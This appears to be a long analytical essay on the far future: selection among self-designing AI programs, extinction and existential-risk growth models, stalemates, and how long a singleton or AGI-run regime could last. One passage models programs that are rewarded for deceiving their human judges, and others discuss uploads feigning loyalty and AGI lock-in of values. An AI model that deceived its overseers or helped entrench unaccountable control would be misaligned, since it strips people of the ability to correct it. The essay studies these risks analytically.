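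Harris pictured the possible programs as an infinite tree. It starts from one program, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might design. No branch leads back to an earlier program. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then the amount of a new program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t+1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here fₘ is m's fitness, the factor by which people multiply its successors, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n. The sum runs over all programs that might design n. People choose f, while Q depends on how the programs work.

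In biology, selection without mutation never lowers a population's average fitness, but in Harris's model average fitness can fall forever. If each program can design only one successor, and that successor is always slightly worse, average fitness keeps falling whatever rewards people choose, because they have nothing better to select.

Long-run success therefore depends on what a program's descendants can do as well as on its own fitness. Harris measured this by the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation over the very long run. If Zₙ(s) is the amount of all descendants that one unit of program n has after s generations, the exponent is

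gₙ = the limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

For example, suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The first line is three times as large after one generation, but after five generations the second is larger, at 16 to about 15.2. Their lineage exponents are 1.5 and 2, so the second line eventually takes over, and people who judged the programs by their immediate performance would have chosen the wrong one.

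A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's long-run growth includes the descendant's. When all the exponents exist, only branches that keep the original program's exponent can hold a lasting share. Other branches may flourish for a while, but their share eventually dwindles. In some trees, a line's growth keeps speeding up and slowing down over ever longer periods, so its average growth rate never settles and it has no single exponent.

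### Keeping a reserve of good programs

Harris looked for conditions that would prevent decline. If every program has at least a 10 percent chance of designing a successor as fit as itself, the long-run average growth factor is at least a tenth of the highest fitness programs can reach. This guarantee is weak, because if the highest fitness is 2, the population might still shrink to a fifth of its size each generation. Average fitness may also rise and fall forever.

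A stronger condition, which Harris called "η-locking", requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness and only produces more locked copies. Harris proved that if this condition holds and fitness cannot exceed some finite level, average fitness rises to the highest value programs can reach, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to that value.

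Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 percent. The proof compares locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 to all other programs. Since some programs come as close to 2 as we like, the locked group eventually includes a line with a fitness such as 1.95, and none of its successors leave the group. The other group can grow by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Most of its members have a fitness of 1.9 or less. Any that are fitter must be unlocked, so at least a tenth of their successors join the locked group, and the rest amount to growth by a factor of at most 1.8. The locked line therefore grows at least 2.6 percent more than the other group in every generation, and the ratio of its size to the other group's increases a thousandfold in about 266 generations.

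The proof does not need "most", because it works for any mix, and it also works for any threshold closer to 2. Eventually, nearly all the programs are locked. If the few unlocked ones keep finding small improvements, newer locked programs may keep replacing older ones. This is close to Bostrom's fossilized world, since almost no individual program can change, but a small and shrinking share of the population remains free to experiment.

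The theorem fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program might then be so successful that its successors outnumber all the locked copies from earlier generations. If most of those successors are useless, and later breakthroughs have the same effect, useless programs can repeatedly make up all but the fraction η of the population. Average fitness still keeps reaching higher peaks, but Harris did not know whether it could keep falling to low levels between them.

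The locking condition also gives people more control than the rest of the model does. Programs would have to be willing to copy themselves without changes, or people would have to save each program and run it again. Either way, people could no longer leave all the design to the programs.

### When the reward misses the goal

Even if fitness rises to its maximum, people may not get what they want. Harris treated fitness as an imperfect predictor of a program's usefulness. If the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness changes smoothly and stays within limits, usefulness ends up at the average for the fittest programs, which may be lower than the average at some other level. For example, usefulness might rise with test scores up to 90 and then fall, because only programs built to pass the test get higher scores. Selection would still carry the population to 100.

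A good average also gives little protection if one bad program can cause a catastrophe. If one program in a billion is dangerous and people run ten billion, about ten dangerous programs are running.

Harris then supposed that people reward programs both for real ability and for skill at deceiving their judges. Fitness is the sum of the two, and a program's skill at deception does not affect its ability to design capable successors. With locking and limited fitness, both rise to their highest reachable values. If ability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the winners have a fitness of 13. An equally able but honest line has a fitness of 10, and after ten generations its size relative to the deceivers has fallen to about 7 percent of what it was at the start. Programs don't have to plan to deceive for this to happen, because any program that happens to impress its judges gets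 more successors.

Harris suggested replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Programs might still find ways to score well without being useful, but deceiving people would no longer help them. This suits a singleton that wants faster calculation, but it is much harder to apply to Bostrom's goal, because we have no objective test for whether an upload is conscious or enjoys its work. So a subsidy for eudaemonic minds would reward any program that could convince officials it was one.

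Harris called his model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, or change their designs in response to other programs or people's actions. Real programs that could study their judges might learn to deceive them much faster. The tree also rules out merging programs or reusing parts of older ones. Bostrom's uploads become collections of modules in this way, so the theorem does not cover his example. Harris also treated the people who allocate computing power as a single decision-maker. If rival companies each chose their own rewards, a company that put safety first might lose business to one that cared only about performance, as Bostrom's cautious country loses ground to its neighbour.

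### Control over rewards and control over variety

Bostrom relied on rewards because he thought nobody could prevent new kinds of agent from appearing without freezing society. Harris's declining line of programs shows that rewards are not always enough, since people can only select from the designs the programs produce. A singleton would therefore need some control over variety, even if that only meant keeping older designs it could return to.

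Shulman described a stricter form of control for uploads. All copies of a saved upload start with the same motives and loyalties, so others can test some copies exhaustively before trusting the rest. The tests would have to detect an upload that was only pretending to be loyal. The copies might also agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience changes their values. These measures would keep a group of uploads unusually loyal, but each deletion would destroy whatever the copy had learned and not passed on.

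Biologists face a smaller version of the problem. *The value of monitoring to control evolving populations* (2014) treats cancer therapy as steering a population of cells with drugs. Its method works backwards from the desired result to find the best action at each step for every state the population might be in. Its introductory example assigns no penalty to the steering. *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019) proposes removing variants at a rate proportional to the penalty for their distance from a target. Under certain mathematical conditions, this can work without detailed knowledge of how the population evolves. A singleton could use the same rule to concentrate its inspectors on the most dangerous lineages.

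To use this rule, the singleton would have to measure how far each lineage is from the target. Biologists can measure a property of a molecule, but if the singleton wanted worthwhile lives, its subjects could fake what it measured. Growth in wealth or population is easier to check. A levy on every lineage that grew faster than 2 percent a year would stop mindless competitors from taking over, even if officials could not tell which ones were mindless. But it would hold back fast-growing eudaemonic lineages equally and leave the whole world much poorer.

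## When growth stops without extinction

A ruler may stop growth on purpose, as Jones's planner does once another year of using a dangerous technology is no longer worth the risk. Disasters could still happen after growth ended, and a population trying to last forever would be exposed to bad luck for an unlimited time. Mathematicians have worked out when such a population is certain to die out and when it has a chance of surviving.

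### Dying out or growing without limit

In a branching process, the simplest random model of a population, each individual has a random number of children, independently of everyone else and with odds that never change. According to *Extinction, Persistence, and Evolution* (Jagers, 2011), such a population either dies out or grows without limit. If individuals have an average of one child or fewer, extinction is certain, unless everyone always has exactly one. If the average is above one, the population may still die out early, but otherwise it grows roughly exponentially.

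Let q be the probability that the descendants of one individual eventually die out, and let pₖ be the probability of having k children. Then

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

The line dies out if the founder has no children or if every child's line dies out, which gives an equation for the probability of extinction. The number 1 always solves this equation, but when the average number of children is above one, a smaller solution gives the true probability. Francis Galton and H. W. Watson missed the smaller solution in 1874 and concluded that every surname must disappear.

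Suppose each individual has two children with probability 0.6 and otherwise none. The average number of children is 1.2, and one individual's line of descent has a two in three chance of dying out. A population with ten founders dies out only if all ten lines do, which has a probability of less than 2 percent. If the chance of having two children falls to 0.5, each generation on average replaces itself, and extinction is certain however many founders there are.

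A growing population can lose most of its families. Jagers calculates that a female harbour seal in the North Atlantic has three daughters on average, yet 65 percent of female lines die out. Thomas Malthus reported that 379 of the 487 bourgeois families of Berne disappeared between 1583 and 1783.

On a finite planet, crowding would eventually reduce the number of surviving children, but it could not keep a population at a steady size for ever. This follows from a more general theorem that Jagers presents. The theorem assumes that, for every population size, the chance of eventual extinction is at least some positive minimum whenever the population is that size or smaller, whatever has happened before. The population then either dies out or grows without limit, with probability one. A population that does not grow without limit keeps returning below some size, and each time it faces at least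 the same chance of extinction, so it eventually dies out. For example, if the chance of dying out is never below one in a million a year, the chance of surviving n years is at most 0.999999ⁿ, which falls towards zero.

The wait for extinction can be extremely long. In another model that Jagers describes, each individual has two children with probability K/(K + N) and otherwise none, where N is the current population. The population tends to grow when below K and shrink when above it, so it fluctuates around K. In a simulation with K = 50, the population was still alive after 10,000 generations. The expected time to extinction rises exponentially with K. If K is 10,000, a population that starts near K lasts more than 10⁶¹ generations on average, according to Jagers's lower bound.

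These figures assume that the only danger is chance variation in the number of children. A war, an epidemic or a failed experiment could kill everyone at once, and a large population offers much less protection against such shared dangers. They are therefore likely to matter far more to a civilisation than chance variation does.

Selection can also lower the population ceiling. In Jagers's example of "evolutionary suicide", a new type crowds out the existing one without suffering from the competition, but the environment can support fewer of the new type. If each new type has a ceiling 20 percent lower than the last, ten replacements cut the ceiling to about 11 percent of its original level, and further replacements eventually lead to extinction. A singleton that controlled which lineages spread could interrupt this process.

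### Risks that add up to a finite total

The general theorem leaves a bounded population one way to last for ever, which is to keep becoming safer. The chance of eventual extinction then has no fixed minimum, so the theorem's assumption fails. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the condition in terms of the hazard rate δ. If X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time, then

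chance of surviving for ever = e^(−X)

This chance is above zero only if X is finite. The following examples all start from a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year.

| Hazard rate after t years | Total risk X | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | Infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1% divided by (1 + t/100) | Infinite | 79% | 0 |
| Falls by 0.1% of itself each year | 1 | 53% | 37% |
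| Falls by 1% of itself each year | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly for the civilisation to last for ever, although it has a 20 percent chance of lasting a billion years. In the fourth row, nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only disasters that people cause, so "surviving for ever" in their analysis means never being wiped out by one of those. They cite an estimate that natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. At a constant rate of exactly 1 in 870,000, humanity would have about a one in three chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years.

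The condition does not directly involve population or output. A society could cap both and still have a chance of lasting forever if it kept finding better ways to prevent disasters.

A singleton could lower the hazard rate by preventing wars between states. But because it sets policy everywhere, a mistake it makes might affect everyone. If separate societies follow different policies, a mistake by one may leave others alive to resettle its land, much as the population of Berne outlived most of its leading families.

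### Why risk may rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is never zero. Each new level may bring both dangers, such as engineered pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines. If people move through the same levels faster, they spend less time at each, so the hazard summed over time falls if it was finite. If the sum was infinite, disaster was already certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent halt makes disaster certain even if further progress would have brought safety.

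Returning to older technology does not solve the problem. If a disaster set the world back to the technology of 1924, the hazard rate might be lower than it is today. But people would then live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialisation again, and if this cycle repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

This argument gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can buy safety. Let A be the highest consumption that technology allows, and x the fraction of it that people actually consume. The planner gives up the rest by banning dangerous methods or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

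δ = constant × A^α × x^β

In the numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard rate and halving x cuts it to a quarter. Technology improves by 2 percent a year, the planner discounts future well-being at the same rate, and the curvature of utility is 1.5. The planner gives well-being a century from now less than a seventh of the weight it gives well-being today, so it is not a longtermist.

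At first, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough to value extra consumption more than a small reduction in risk. The hazard rate doubles every 35 years, reaches 0.1 percent in the year that represents the present, and peaks about 25 years later at nearly 0.18 percent. By then extra consumption is worth less and people have more to lose, so the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety.

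In the long run, x falls by 1.2 percent a year. Consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year because technology improves faster than x falls. The hazard rate declines by 0.4 percent a year, and humanity's chance of surviving forever, from the present, is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall of the hazard rate an existential risk Kuznets curve and compare it to the path of pollution in Stokey's model.

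The 65 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to match the present hazard rate to a figure used by Nicholas Stern and to make the curve easy to see. Survival also depends on curvature. If curvature is exactly 1, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival, as in the second row of the table above. If curvature is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant positive level.

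A singleton with other preferences could choose a different path. The next table uses the same formula to compare three policies that start now. The first and third rows are new calculations.

| Policy | Hazard rate | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and consumption both stop growing | Stays at 0.1% | 0 |
| The planner's policy | Rises to nearly 0.18%, then falls | 65% |
| Consumption stops growing, technology improves by 2% a year, and all the gains go to safety | Falls by 2% a year | 95% |

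Under the safest of the three policies, living standards plateau while technology keeps advancing. The planner rejects it because its benefits come too late to count for much. A more patient planner would choose a policy closer to it. If the rate of time preference were 0.2 percent, the hazard rate at any given level of technology would eventually be about a sixth of its value in the original example.

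The third policy works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, new technology adds danger at least as fast as people can reduce it by spending the extra output on safety, so the hazard rate cannot fall unless consumption also falls. *‘Existential Risk and Growth’ Deep Dive #1* describes a similar case in a 2019 version of the model, where civilisation eventually destroys itself even if almost everyone works on safety.

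A singleton that stopped technological progress could still delay disaster by making people poorer. Under the same formula, cutting consumption to a tenth of its present level would reduce the hazard rate from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent. Humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but disaster would still be certain eventually.

### When stopping is the safest choice

The danger may come from developing new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk", and the danger of remaining at a given level of technology "state risk". If there is only transition risk, a complete halt is the safest policy. Jones assumed this in his model of AI, where the danger ends when the planner stops using the technology.

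Under pure transition risk, slowing down need not help, because if each new technology carries the same risk whenever people develop it, only the number of technologies matters. Slowing down does help if experiments are more dangerous when people run several at the same time. Some safety measures, however, may be a reason to run experiments at the same time. Testing waste water for pathogens costs the same whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky experiments, so one system could protect against many experiments at once. Protective equipment offers no such saving, because every laboratory needs its own.

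In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, unlike under state risk, a planner can avoid all danger by holding consumption at 1. The hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, which is zero at that level and rises steadily when consumption grows exponentially. A planner who kept growing would eventually lose everything, since the model includes no way to spend on safety. Whether stopping growth is safe therefore depends on whether existing technology is already dangerous and whether later technology would make us safer.

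Both kinds of risk probably exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, argues that leaders should treat speed as the way to escape danger. It notes that richer societies give up more for safety, but its general advice to speed up is stronger than the model supports. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can raise or lower transition risk, and they state explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technology.

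They also give an example in which faster growth is fatal. Danger increases with technology, while safety measures improve on a timetable that does not depend on technology. If protection reduces the hazard rate in proportion to 1/t² and technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite. If technology grows as t^1.5, the total risk is infinite and survival is impossible. This could happen if laws or international trust improve at a pace that does not depend on how fast laboratories work.

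A temporary boom may not help either. *Deep Dive #1* considers thirty years of faster growth followed by thirty years of slower growth that cancel it out. People face extra danger during the boom, and after the slowdown they are no richer or more willing to pay for safety than they would have been without it.

A singleton could bring safety policy closer to the planner's, because no country could gain by ignoring the rules. This would help only if the singleton wanted safety and judged the dangers well. It could also speed up protective technologies while holding back dangerous ones, which may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

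### Limits set by space and by organisation

Growth may also stop because the economy runs out of room. Space travel would postpone this, but because nothing can travel faster than light, the reachable volume can grow no faster than the cube of time. Its growth rate after t years is therefore at most 3/t a year, or 3 percent after a century, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.03 percent after ten thousand. Between years 1,000 and 10,000 the volume could increase a thousandfold. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would grow that much in about 350 years.

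The volume still has no upper limit. Jagers's general theorem does not require exponential growth, so a population that filled this volume would count as growing without limit. The volume has an upper limit only when the expansion of space puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

Growth that never stops may still be too slow for safety. If technology in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model grows in proportion to tᵏ, the hazard rate falls in proportion to t^(−k/5) with the numbers in their example. The total risk is finite only if k is greater than 5, so growth in proportion to t³ would not be enough. If the curvature of utility were 3 instead of 1.5, any k above 2 would be enough. But these results apply to the consumption that technology makes possible. A civilisation might go on learning how to prevent disasters long after its territory and consumption had almost stopped growing.

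A singleton cannot remove a physical limit, but it can choose how quickly to approach one. It can also prevent the kind of race in which Hanson's colonists use up most of the resources they reach.

Other limits come from how people organise themselves. Day and Walter (1988), in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, model a series of ways of life, such as hunting and settled farming, each of which combines a technology with the administration it requires. Groups that become too large are hard to coordinate, so they split, and the new groups spread until they have filled the available land. Growth can then continue only if people adopt a new way of life, which requires a population large enough to run its administration.

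In Day and Walter's model, population may level off or fluctuate if no suitable way of life is within reach. It may also overshoot and collapse, after which people return to an older way of life and their numbers begin to grow again. Day and Walter mention ancient Egypt and Teotihuacan, a city in ancient Mexico, as examples of collapse. Growth in the model can therefore stop for a very long time without anyone wanting it to and without everyone dying.

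A singleton could gather enough people and resources to start a new way of life that no single group could manage alone. But it could not solve problems of size by splitting into independent groups, because it would no longer be a singleton. It would have to delegate while keeping the power to overrule the groups it created.

### Stalemate between rivals

Growth can also stop because people fight over what they already have. In *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024), two agents own shares s and 1 − s of a pie of size π. In each period, each agent either adds ω to the pie or tries to increase its own share by κ. If both try to take from each other, their shares stay the same and the pie does not grow. Neither agent can shrink the pie afterwards.

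Suppose that the other agent is adding to the pie. An agent that also adds ends the period with s(π + 2ω), while one that takes ends with (s + κ)(π + ω). Adding is better in the short run only if

κ(π + ω) < sω

The same condition holds if the other agent is trying to take. Only the left side grows with the pie, so taking eventually becomes more attractive for both agents.

If each agent owns half, with κ = 1/8 and ω = 1, adding benefits an agent only while π is below 3. The table shows each agent's income for a small pie and a larger one.

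| Pie at the start of the period | Both add | One takes and the other adds | Both try to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 each | Taker 0.94, other 0.56 | 0.25 each |
| 4.5 | 3.25 each | Taker 3.44, other 2.06 | 2.25 each |

When the pie is 0.5, each agent does better by adding, whatever the other does. When it is 4.5, each does better by taking, although both would be better off if both added. A pie that starts at 0.5 grows by 2 in each of the first two periods and then stops at 4.5. With other starting points, it may stop anywhere between 3 and 5.

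In many repeated games, patient players can keep cooperating by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. In this game the threat is too weak, because an agent that takes a larger share can defend it forever. Suppose both agents value income one period later at 90 percent of income now. Endless cooperation would then be worth 10π + 200 to them together, where π is the size of the pie. To stop both from taking a larger share and then defending it, cooperation would have to be worth at least 12.5(π + 1), which is impossible once π is larger than 75.

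Both agents can foresee that cooperation will end by then. In the last period before it ends, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so each does whatever benefits it most in that period. The same reasoning applies to the period before that, and so on back to a pie of 3. Greater patience would raise the figure of 75, but growth would still stop at the same point.

The pie can grow larger when shares are unequal. If the pie starts at 3.5 and the two agents own equal shares, neither adds anything. If one agent owns three quarters, that agent still gains by adding, while the other tries to take. The pie stops growing at 4.5, by which point the larger share has fallen to five eighths.

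The result depends on the assumption that each contribution adds a fixed amount to the pie. If contributions add a percentage of the pie instead, and the percentage is high enough, growth may continue. Growth models often assume this, so stalemate is a less convincing account of whole economies than of organisations or markets. Delgado-Vega and Lee reply that recent research casts doubt on exponential returns. Growth may also continue if conflict destroys enough of the pie to make punishment effective, or if taking becomes harder quickly enough as the pie grows.

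The evidence offered for the model is consistent with it but does not rule out another explanation. In the early 1900s, two competing steamship lines advertised the pleasures of travel by water, which brought customers to both. By the early 1980s, when the American fast-food market was growing slowly, its firms were competing for one another's customers. But firms might behave this way because a mature market has few new customers left to attract. That would be a case of diminishing returns, which does not require the unravelling in the model.

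Growth can stop without a singleton, as it does in stalemate, and a singleton might restart it. If one agent owned the whole pie and nobody could take any of it, κ would in effect be zero, and adding to the pie would always be worthwhile. The singleton would also have to want a larger pie. Delgado-Vega and Lee do not model the removal of a rival, although they note that growth may continue in some cases where one agent owns everything. A singleton that owned nothing could have much the same effect by enforcing property rights so well that the two agents could not take from each other.

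A singleton without outside rivals could still face a stalemate among its own factions. Delgado-Vega and Lee cite the American civil rights organisation SNCC, where new resources from the Kennedy administration in 1961 set off a serious conflict between members with different plans. They also discuss the economist Mancur Olson's argument that long periods of stability allow interest groups to form and fight over the distribution of income. By this argument, a singleton that kept the peace for centuries would give such groups an unusually long time to grow.

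### Whether a plateau can last

Bostrom objects that a lasting technological plateau would require everyone to keep obeying the decision to stop. This objection is strong in a world of independent states, but it does not apply to a stalemate, where growth stops although nobody has agreed to stop it. However, the stalemate would also have to last. If each century brought a 1 percent chance that one side would win or an invention would make growth worthwhile again, the stalemate would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

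A singleton could meet the objection by enforcing a ban on new technology, but it would then face the problem of a constant hazard rate. For humanity to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, that rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 95,000 a year, roughly a hundredth of the 0.1 percent in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. The singleton might get closer to that rate without inventing anything, by dismantling nuclear weapons or closing dangerous laboratories. But each step lowers the rate only once, so the rate stops falling when no steps remain.

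The singleton would also have to control population. Bostrom (2009), in a later printing of the same paper, pointed out that human evolution is continuing and that Malthus would eventually be right if social and economic conditions stayed the same. If a group with an inherited preference for large families starts at 1 percent of the population and grows by 1 percent a year while the rest of the population stays constant, it would outnumber everyone else after about 460 years. With no new technology to raise output, living standards would fall unless the singleton limited births or made large families more expensive.

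Bostrom's conclusion is therefore convincing when applied to a halt to all technological progress, even if a singleton could enforce one. But a singleton that capped only population and consumption could keep lowering the hazard rate as long as the regime enforcing the cap stayed in power.

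## Whether one agent's control can last

A cap on population or a levy on the fastest-growing lineage works only while someone enforces it. Suppose that a singleton forms about once in 1,000 years when the world has none, and that each singleton lasts 500 years on average. The world then spends a third of its time under a singleton, and competition shapes its evolution the rest of the time.

In the two-lineage example, suppose that every singleton imposes the 1 percent levy that keeps the shares constant, and that the levy lapses when the singleton falls. Over 15,000 years, the faster lineage then gains as much ground, on average, as it would in 10,000 years without any singletons, so the singletons only delay the outcome. To keep the shares constant in the long run, each singleton would have to take 3 percent a year, which would make the faster lineage lose ground twice as quickly under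 a singleton as it gains ground without one.

A short-lived singleton can still leave permanent marks, for example by wiping out a lineage or burning an irreplaceable fuel. But for its preferences to keep deciding the path, its failure rate, like the hazard rate of a civilisation, must fall towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite. If the rate starts at 1 in 500 a year and each year's rate is 1 percent lower than the last, the singleton has an 82 percent chance of lasting forever, compared with 14 percent if each year's rate is only 0.1 percent lower.

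Even a 14 percent chance of lasting may be enough for permanent control to arise eventually. If humanity survives and new singletons keep forming with the same odds, one will last, after about seven attempts on average. The long run then depends on the preferences of the first singleton that lasts. If singletons differ in how hard they try to stay in power, the one that lasts is more likely to put power above its other goals.

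### What has ended regimes so far

States have not generally become safer with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states with methods commonly used for deaths of organisms and failures of machines. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Once the risk stopped rising, a few states could last for millennia by luck alone. If the risk settled at half a percent a year, for example, about one in 150 of the states that reached this stage would last another thousand years.

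The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, found that the failure rate in some countries was high, then low, then high again, while other countries followed different curves.

Conquest ended some premodern states, and a singleton has no neighbours to conquer it. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of farming states in the Old World in which states can be invaded or collapse from within. A simulated state collapses when its growing population fills all the elite positions. About 30 percent of the states collapse, and growing neighbours annex the rest. Few rivals are strong enough to invade the largest empires, but all of these empires collapse from within. Being safe from invasion therefore does not make a state last long if the cause of internal collapse remains. A singleton might remove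 this particular cause by controlling population or finding other roles for ambitious people.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, have been short-lived by nature or by accident, and summarised his answer for Econlib (2005). Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* identifies foreign armies and successors who loosened control as two causes in Caplan's account.

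Caplan thought the two causes were connected. To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it, so it has reason to shield them from foreign ideas. But a regime that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut out other ideas without falling behind. He concluded that the main political danger was movement towards world government, and the main technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession.

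The argument explains why a singleton might outlast earlier dictatorships, but three regimes are too few to show how long one would last. North Korea has already passed power down twice within one family despite a much richer rival next door. One reader of Caplan's summary argued that a world ruler would lack a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers. Another suggested that the ruler's subjects would have no better country to compare their own with. Both effects seem plausible, but the first would weaken the ruler's control and the second would strengthen it.

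### Disobedience and drift

A ruler needs other people or machines to carry out orders. If each of six levels of officials carries out 95 percent of what the level above intended, only about 74 percent of the original intention reaches the bottom. A ruler can add inspectors, but the inspectors need supervision too. Harsh rule makes the problem worse, because a ruler who has made many enemies has more to lose and may choose loyal subordinates over competent ones. The ruler then hears less bad news and makes more mistakes.

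Using identical machines as guards would make a lone traitor less likely but a mass betrayal more likely. Suppose a ruler has 100 guards, each with a 1 percent chance of being disloyal. If the guards are independent, on average one will be disloyal, and a disloyal majority is practically impossible. If all 100 are copies of one program, there is a 99 percent chance that all are loyal and a 1 percent chance that all are disloyal. To protect against both dangers, a ruler could use several unrelated designs, but would then have to make sure that each was loyal.

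A regime can also survive while its aims change. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan argues that revolutions bring ruthless, risk-taking believers to power, while stable dictatorships attract cautious opportunists. After two generations, the opportunists far outnumber the believers. China's Communist Party, for example, stayed in power after Mao but moved towards a market economy. A forecaster who correctly predicted the party's survival could still have been wrong about growth.

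Caplan attributes this drift to selection within the ruling group, but values may drift without much selection. Tomasik notes that human values still change considerably today, although evolutionary pressure on them is fairly weak, except in cases such as religious rules about childbearing (the Shakers forbade it, while Catholicism forbids birth control). He expects future agents' values to look very different from ours, partly because social change is unpredictable. A singleton that had stopped all competition between lineages would therefore still need a way to keep its own preferences fixed.

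### Decay without competition

Robin Hanson, who has modelled colonists racing one another across space, doubts that central design can replace selection for long. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he argues that competition explains most of the large trends in history, while plans mainly explain details. He is sceptical that a single AGI, free of internal conflict, will become all-powerful and immortal and reshape the universe to fit its values. He thinks the complex structures people build to overrule competition consistently "rot". In his view, a world government strong enough to suppress competition would probably also forbid interstellar colonies, since they could escape its control. As that government decayed, it would cause civilisation to decline too.

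Hanson describes how this might happen in *Will World Government Rot?*. As programmers add features to a large piece of software and adapt it to new machines, they create links between parts that used to be separate. Each new change then affects more of the system and takes more work. Ten parts can have at most 45 pairwise links, but a hundred parts can have 4,950. Restructuring can make the software flexible again for a while, but programmers almost always end up replacing it.

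Law can follow a similar course. Hanson notes that the Roman emperor Justinian had the legal code simplified, and that a later version spread across Europe under Napoleon. He also points to industries that innovate much less when a few firms dominate them, and to nuclear power, whose rising costs he blames on strict regulation. In contrast, the biosphere as a whole has kept accumulating innovations, although its organisms age and die.

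These comparisons support the view that large systems become harder to change, but not that they must collapse. Hanson reports that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. *The mortality of companies* cites similar evidence from Italy, Spain and France, where firms' lifespans roughly fit a constant death rate. Growth would plateau under a singleton that stopped innovating but stayed in power, while a singleton that collapsed would let competition return.

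The software example also suggests a remedy. A company can replace its software without giving up ownership of the business, and a singleton might likewise replace its institutions while keeping supreme authority. But whoever designs the new institutions might use the opportunity to take power. A singleton could also let regions try different policies and copy whatever worked. Hanson asks whether keeping global governance simple and modular would be enough. One of his readers recommended that a world government deal only with planet-wide threats and human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units, so that their failures would stay separate.

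Hanson later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that works well but pursues bad values. He had been considering futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets help choose policies. *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that competent government can survive with less competition, so its culture may drift further before anyone corrects it. This weakens any claim that decay will reliably end a bad singleton.

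### The case for very long stability

In their 2022 paper *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could keep a regime stable for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that people could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values and build institutions of AGI systems that would competently pursue those values for that long. They do not predict that anyone will do this.

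The argument begins with digital storage. A human tradition changes a little each time someone teaches it, but a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differ. Suppose that each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year, independently of the others, and that once a year a computer restores each bit to the value held by most copies. A file of a million billion bits stored in three copies would have about 3,000 errors after the first year. With seven copies, the chance of even one error in a million years is about 3.5 percent. With eleven, the chance of an error in a trillion years is less than one in two million.

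A written record of values leaves room for dispute about what its writers would have wanted in a new situation, as old constitutions show. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest also preserving minds, such as detailed computer emulations of the people whose values the institution serves. Officials could consult these minds about new questions and reset them to the original copy before their views changed. AGI systems do not die of old age, so the institution would not need to find new leaders. It could test its systems against earlier versions to detect drift, and store copies far enough apart that a local disaster would not destroy them all.

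The proposal offers a technical answer to Caplan's problem of succession and to Tomasik's drift of values. It addresses disobedience only by assuming that people have solved the alignment problem and can build AGI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals. The institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it.

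Error correction works so well in the example because the errors are independent. Extra copies do not help if they all contain the same mistake, or if the official in charge of them orders every copy changed. An attacker who found a flaw in one AGI system could exploit it in all the identical ones. Over a million years, these shared failures would matter far more than random damage to a file. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, an institution would need an average failure rate from all causes of no more than about 1 in 9.5 million a year. Nobody has enough experience with such institutions to estimate rates that low.

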